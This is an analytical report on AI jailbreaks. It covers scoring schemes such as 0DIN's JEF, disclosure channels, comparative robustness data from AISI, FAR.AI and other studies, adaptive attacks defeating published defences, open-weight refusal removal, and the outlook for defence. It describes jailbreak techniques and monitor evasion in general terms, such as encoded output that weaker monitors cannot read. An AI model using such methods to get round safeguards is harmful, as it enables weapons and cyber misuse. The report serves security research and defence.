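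A jailbreak score that depends on the alternatives available to attackers can fall while overall risk rises. If a careless company releases a very capable model with no safeguards, attackers gain nothing by jailbreaking other models of similar ability, so the scores for those jailbreaks fall. The scores still help a developer decide what to fix first, but a government can't use them to judge whether overall risk is rising. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall risk depends most on the least safeguarded models that attackers can reach.

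0DIN, a company that buys reports of jailbreaks, uses a different kind of score to sort the hundreds it receives each month. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* is

$$\text{JEF} = 10\,(0.25\,B_V + 0.15\,B_M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F).$$

Here $B_V$ is the share of tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, $B_M$ is the share of tested models it affects, $R$ is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and $F$ is the average quality of the answers. Each ranges from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%, scores 6.95.

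Suppose the hypothetical jailbreak worked on one of five companies, two of ten models and two of three subjects, with answers of 90% quality. Its score would be 5.5, and would stay at 5.5 after publication and after free models had overtaken it, unless it spread to other models or stopped working. The formula has no term for how easy a technique is to find or use, or for what attackers could do without it. It also gives broader techniques higher scores. A jailbreak of one model out of ten on a single subject can score at most 3.65, however dangerous the answer, because 0DIN sets $R$ to zero if a technique can't be redirected to other subjects.

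This suits a buyer who wants techniques that work in many places, and the formula is easier to apply consistently than a judgement about expert attackers. The Forum's scale is better suited to deciding whether to call in staff at the weekend. But version 1.0 is a draft, open to comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it until then. It also covers only cyber-attacks, so a jailbreak that helps with a biological weapon needs a different scale.

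### Where to report a jailbreak

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere safe to report it. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both have a stake in better treatment for such researchers, but they also have first-hand knowledge of the system. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

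As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both required researchers to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed. If a technique also worked on another company's model, the researcher who found it might not be allowed to tell that company.

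Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, although it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of government pressure rather than the seriousness of cyber jailbreaks, since jailbreaks involving weapons are at least as serious. The timing supports them, but another possible reason is that cybersecurity has many defenders who can use a published flaw to protect themselves, while there is no obvious equivalent for chemical weapons.

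They want developers to publish their grading criteria, accept reports year-round and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Agreements would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. In the longer run, they propose an independent clearing house that would receive and grade reports, alert every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long fixes took.

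The model for reporting flaws in AI systems is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. No company owns a flaw reported there or can suppress it indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process. The tool works only if developers choose to take part.

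Independent grading would have been useful in June. The government heard about the Fable jailbreak from an investor in the model's developer, and the public heard about its severity mainly from the developer and from officials in a dispute with it. A clearing house could have tested the technique on other models and published a summary before anyone ordered a shutdown. But it might have struggled to act within a day, and a government that thinks national security is at stake may not wait.

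Secrecy periods are the hardest part of the system to copy. They work for software because the details usually lose much of their value to attackers once people have installed the patch. A jailbreak report can remain useful to attackers after the fix, because they may learn from it how to write a variant that the new classifier misses, or try the same technique on an open-weight model that nobody will ever update. Publishing only a general description reduces this danger but makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the developer has fixed the problem.

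## Are attackers or defenders gaining ground?

Some commercial models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, and breaking a well-defended one can now take an expert hours instead of minutes. But experts still manage it, and other widely used models remain easy to break. Whether defenders are gaining ground depends on the model, the attacker, and whether progress means making jailbreaks harder or preventing them entirely.

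### What it costs to break a model

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

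AISI credits the extra layers of safeguards that several companies added, such as real-time conversation monitors, and their efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. But two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI doesn't name them. If they came from different companies, some of the gap may reflect differences between the developers rather than change over the six months. Both tests also concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

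FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) estimated the cost in dollars. The researchers built 1,000 attacks by combining techniques from their list at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of 72 harmful requests in any one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

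| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. By these estimates, a random search costs at least 240 times as much against Claude Fable 5 as against Grok 4.5.

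The zeros don't rule out the possibility that a small share of combinations work. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. FAR.AI puts the number of valid combinations at over 100 million, so 0.3% would be over 300,000.

The automatic judges also missed 23.6% of real successes when the researchers checked them against human labels, and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, an attack that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal, so the table could omit an attack that would be very useful to a criminal. The ranking is probably still right, since the researchers found no sign that judging errors changed the comparison between models.

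### What determined attackers can still do

By its 2025 report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI later broke two models that had withstood FAR.AI's tests, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It developed a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, without seeming to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked on fixing the specific jailbreaks before launch, but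 AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI gave AISI's testers help that a real attacker wouldn't get. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. A real attacker who gets a refusal has to guess which safeguard caused it, and so might need much longer than AISI did.

Published defences have done even worse than commercial ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table gives one example of each kind of defence.

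| How the defence works | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Prompt Guard similarly stopped nearly all the heuristic attacks in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks, but adaptive prompt injections got past a version of it more than 90% of the time.

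Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. On a selection of the defences and tasks, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The participants together had many more chances than the program, so this doesn't show that a typical person beats it.

The results closely resemble those of the 2018 and 2020 re-examinations of image defences, but they don't measure how much harder each defence made the attacker's job. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence would break, so they deliberately allowed a lot of computing power and, for some detectors, gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times as much work could therefore look as bad in their results as one that did nothing. They accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated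 attackers.

### Does each generation resist better?

Models have improved a great deal over several generations, but less consistently from one release to the next. *aiXamine* (2026) gives models robustness scores out of 100. The overall score averages three tests, one of which uses PAIR, an adaptive attack.

| Developer | Models compared | Score against PAIR | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 5, then 75 | 51, then 90 |
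| Anthropic | Claude-3.5 and Claude-4.5 | 41, then 96 | 71, then 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 | 0, then 38 | 47, then 78 |

All three developers made real progress, although PAIR dates from 2023, so they have had plenty of time to train against it. The overall scores make some models look safer than they are. Gemini 3, for example, scored about 95 and 96 on the two other tests but only 20 against PAIR.

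Newer models can also be easier to break than the ones they replace. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models, the newest of which is Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

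| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search over many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both of the above, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Most of the difference between the two Fable models comes from persuasion, which worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. The gap in adaptive search is smaller than it looks, because Fable 5 more often gave no answer. Among the prompts each model answered, the search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1.

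These results don't prove that Anthropic weakened its model, because better attacks could explain some or all of the increase. Franco used another language model to write the attacks and switched to a newer one before testing Fable 5.1. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the two explanations.

Other releases improved in some respects but not in others. Using attacks chosen by experts, FAR.AI found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

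GPT-5.6 Sol was about as hard to jailbreak as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested the models without their surrounding safeguards. The main change was in the safeguards, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as before. Some of what they block will be harmless, and OpenAI lets users send blocked prompts to a less capable model.

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks, which used over 700,000 GPU hours, shows how much the outer layers matter. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 83.0% of cybersecurity tasks in a test set, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it completed 10.0%, and after further fixes it completed none. That last result applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had already studied, and AISI was still finding others.

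### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the attacks tested can adapt. In Franco's tests of Fable 5, fixed disguises succeeded 0.04% of the time and adaptive search 5.02%. FAR.AI tested only static attacks because searching against a live model is too expensive to repeat for thousands of combinations. The methods it left out include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore resist all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks within days of launch, even though AISI had repeatedly broken it beforehand.

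The studies also measure different things. In Franco's study, an attack counted if it worked on a single request, and the requests included milder subjects such as misinformation. FAR.AI looked for a single technique that worked on most of the requests in a dangerous subject. Fable 5 can therefore be jailbroken hundreds of times by Franco's measure without FAR.AI finding such a technique.

Developers have a reason to care more about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI argues that a serious cyber-attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so having to find a new jailbreak for each would make the effort grow exponentially. That seems too strong. If an attack has 50 steps and each jailbreak attempt works 5% of the time, an attacker who can retry each step separately needs an average of 20 attempts per step, or 1,000 in all. The effort grows in proportion to the number of steps, and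 would grow exponentially only if a refusal sent the attacker back to the beginning. But 1,000 attempts would give the developer many chances to notice and close the account.

Finding a jailbreak takes much more expertise than using one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than the 7 hours its expert took. But if the expert shared the jailbreak with 1,000 people, those 7 hours would average about 25 seconds per person. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak therefore matters less if the jailbreak spreads before the developer blocks it. Similarly, FAR.AI's random attacks took no skill to assemble, but experts had built the toolkit.

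Combinations chosen by the expert were also much more likely to be universal jailbreaks than random ones. On Grok 4.5, the rates were 77% and 6.3%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points more reliably, since the pairs of model and subject that did badly against random attacks also did badly against the expert's. A low-effort random search can therefore give developers a good idea of where an expert would succeed.

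How hard a model is to jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak models for requests outside biological misuse, partly because some safeguards cover only one subject. Dangerous biology also has fewer innocent uses, so a developer can block more of it without annoying people. Cyber requests are harder to screen because defenders and criminals often ask the same questions. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in its tests but 80.6% of the cyber cases. The test sets differ, so the two rates aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is consistent with AISI's finding.

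Less dangerous subjects can have much weaker protection. On requests about psychological manipulation, attacks using persuasion succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Even if defenders are winning in biology, that is little evidence of how often the same model helps people deceive one another.

### Why capability barely predicts robustness

AISI found only a weak relationship between models' capability and their resistance to jailbreaks, although more capable models might be expected to resist better because they are better at recognising disguised requests. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of capability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success ($R^2 = 0.097$).

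$R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on another quantity accounts for. Here capability accounts for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Using that line to predict each model's robustness would give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time.

The relationship may be weak because a more capable model can be better both at understanding its developer's rules and at following an attacker's instructions. If a weaker model monitors it, the Base64 problem can also return, with the attacker using a language or code that only the main model can read.

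AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences. FAR.AI's results fit this, since all four models in its main comparison were their developers' flagships. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with a model in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its layers that July.

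A low $R^2$ is consistent with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Newer models can be both more capable and more robust because their developers spent more on each, even if capability by itself contributes little to robustness. This $R^2$ comes from a single competition on AI agent security, and the relationship might be stronger for chatbots. Still, the low value is a good reason not to assume that jailbreaks will disappear as models become more capable.

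### How open-weight models limit the defenders' gains

In *aiXamine*, two open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 family scored over 99 for jailbreak resistance, higher than every hosted model. These scores measure how the models respond to adversarial prompts, but someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need to write one. According to AISI, basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and anyone running their own copy can switch off any separate monitors. The developer can't patch that copy after it has been downloaded.

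Researchers already use such models as tools. Franco used open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed to generate attacks that broke hosted models. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests. A criminal could do the same without relying on a company that might close their account.

Safeguards on hosted models can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as the best closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Even perfect safeguards on every hosted model would therefore have delayed attackers' access to such abilities for less time in 2026 than in 2025.

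AISI still considers the delay valuable. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a new ability and when attackers can easily use it. Software companies could use a few months to find and fix flaws with the new model before criminals had one as capable. A few months would help much less against a biological weapon, because governments can't develop and distribute a vaccine as quickly as a company can update a program.

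Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have no dangerous ability to unlock. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and did little damage to their legitimate uses. But the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning, so someone with the missing data might be able to restore the ability. Filtering may also be less suitable for preventing cyber-attacks, because finding flaws in programs takes much of the same knowledge as writing programs.

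### Can defence catch up?

FAR.AI gives the most optimistic answer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says, "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness FAR.AI's researchers found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the leaderboard paper, took a similar view when he and Barton-Cooper responded to Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work.

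FAR.AI's results are strong evidence that Grok and Gemini could be much harder to break. They are weaker evidence that defenders can stop every attacker, because the tests used mostly public techniques and left out adaptive attacks. AISI has found weaknesses in models from the companies whose models passed.

Defenders have some lasting advantages over attackers. A company can monitor the model's internal activity and its reasoning before the user sees an answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* points out that the reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so a monitor may be able to recognise a harmful answer there even if the final text is in code. A company can also see attempts from all its users and use each successful attack it detects to improve its defences.

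AISI takes a position between the optimists and the sceptics. It reports significant progress in some systems but says that safeguards won't prevent all misuse. Xander Davies, lead author on AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking paper, has also worked with Gleave on attacks against layered safeguards, so both have direct evidence that layers can fail, whatever they expect from future defences.

The sceptics, Rando and colleagues, set a higher standard and judge defences by the worst case. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, also worked with Nasr on *The Attacker Moves Second*. The later experiments support the sceptics' position, as do theorems that rule out perfect defences under certain assumptions. But Nasr and colleagues don't claim that a good defence is impossible. They want designers to try much harder to break their own defences before calling them robust.

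The disagreement is partly about how much time and money an attack must take before a defence counts as secure. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence isn't truly secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. By that standard, a defence that can be beaten with $14,000 or 7 hours of an expert's time is far from secure. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to ensure that finding them takes considerable time and effort. That is a reasonable aim for a company that can monitor its users and respond, but it offers little protection against a well-funded group that needs only a few answers.

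Automation could make expert time a poor measure of security. Franco's adaptive attacks used no human expert and usually succeeded within one or two rounds of rewriting. Developers are automating too, and few attackers could afford a search as large as OpenAI's, which would have cost over $700,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. But attackers don't have to match that spending, because they need only one weakness that OpenAI missed.
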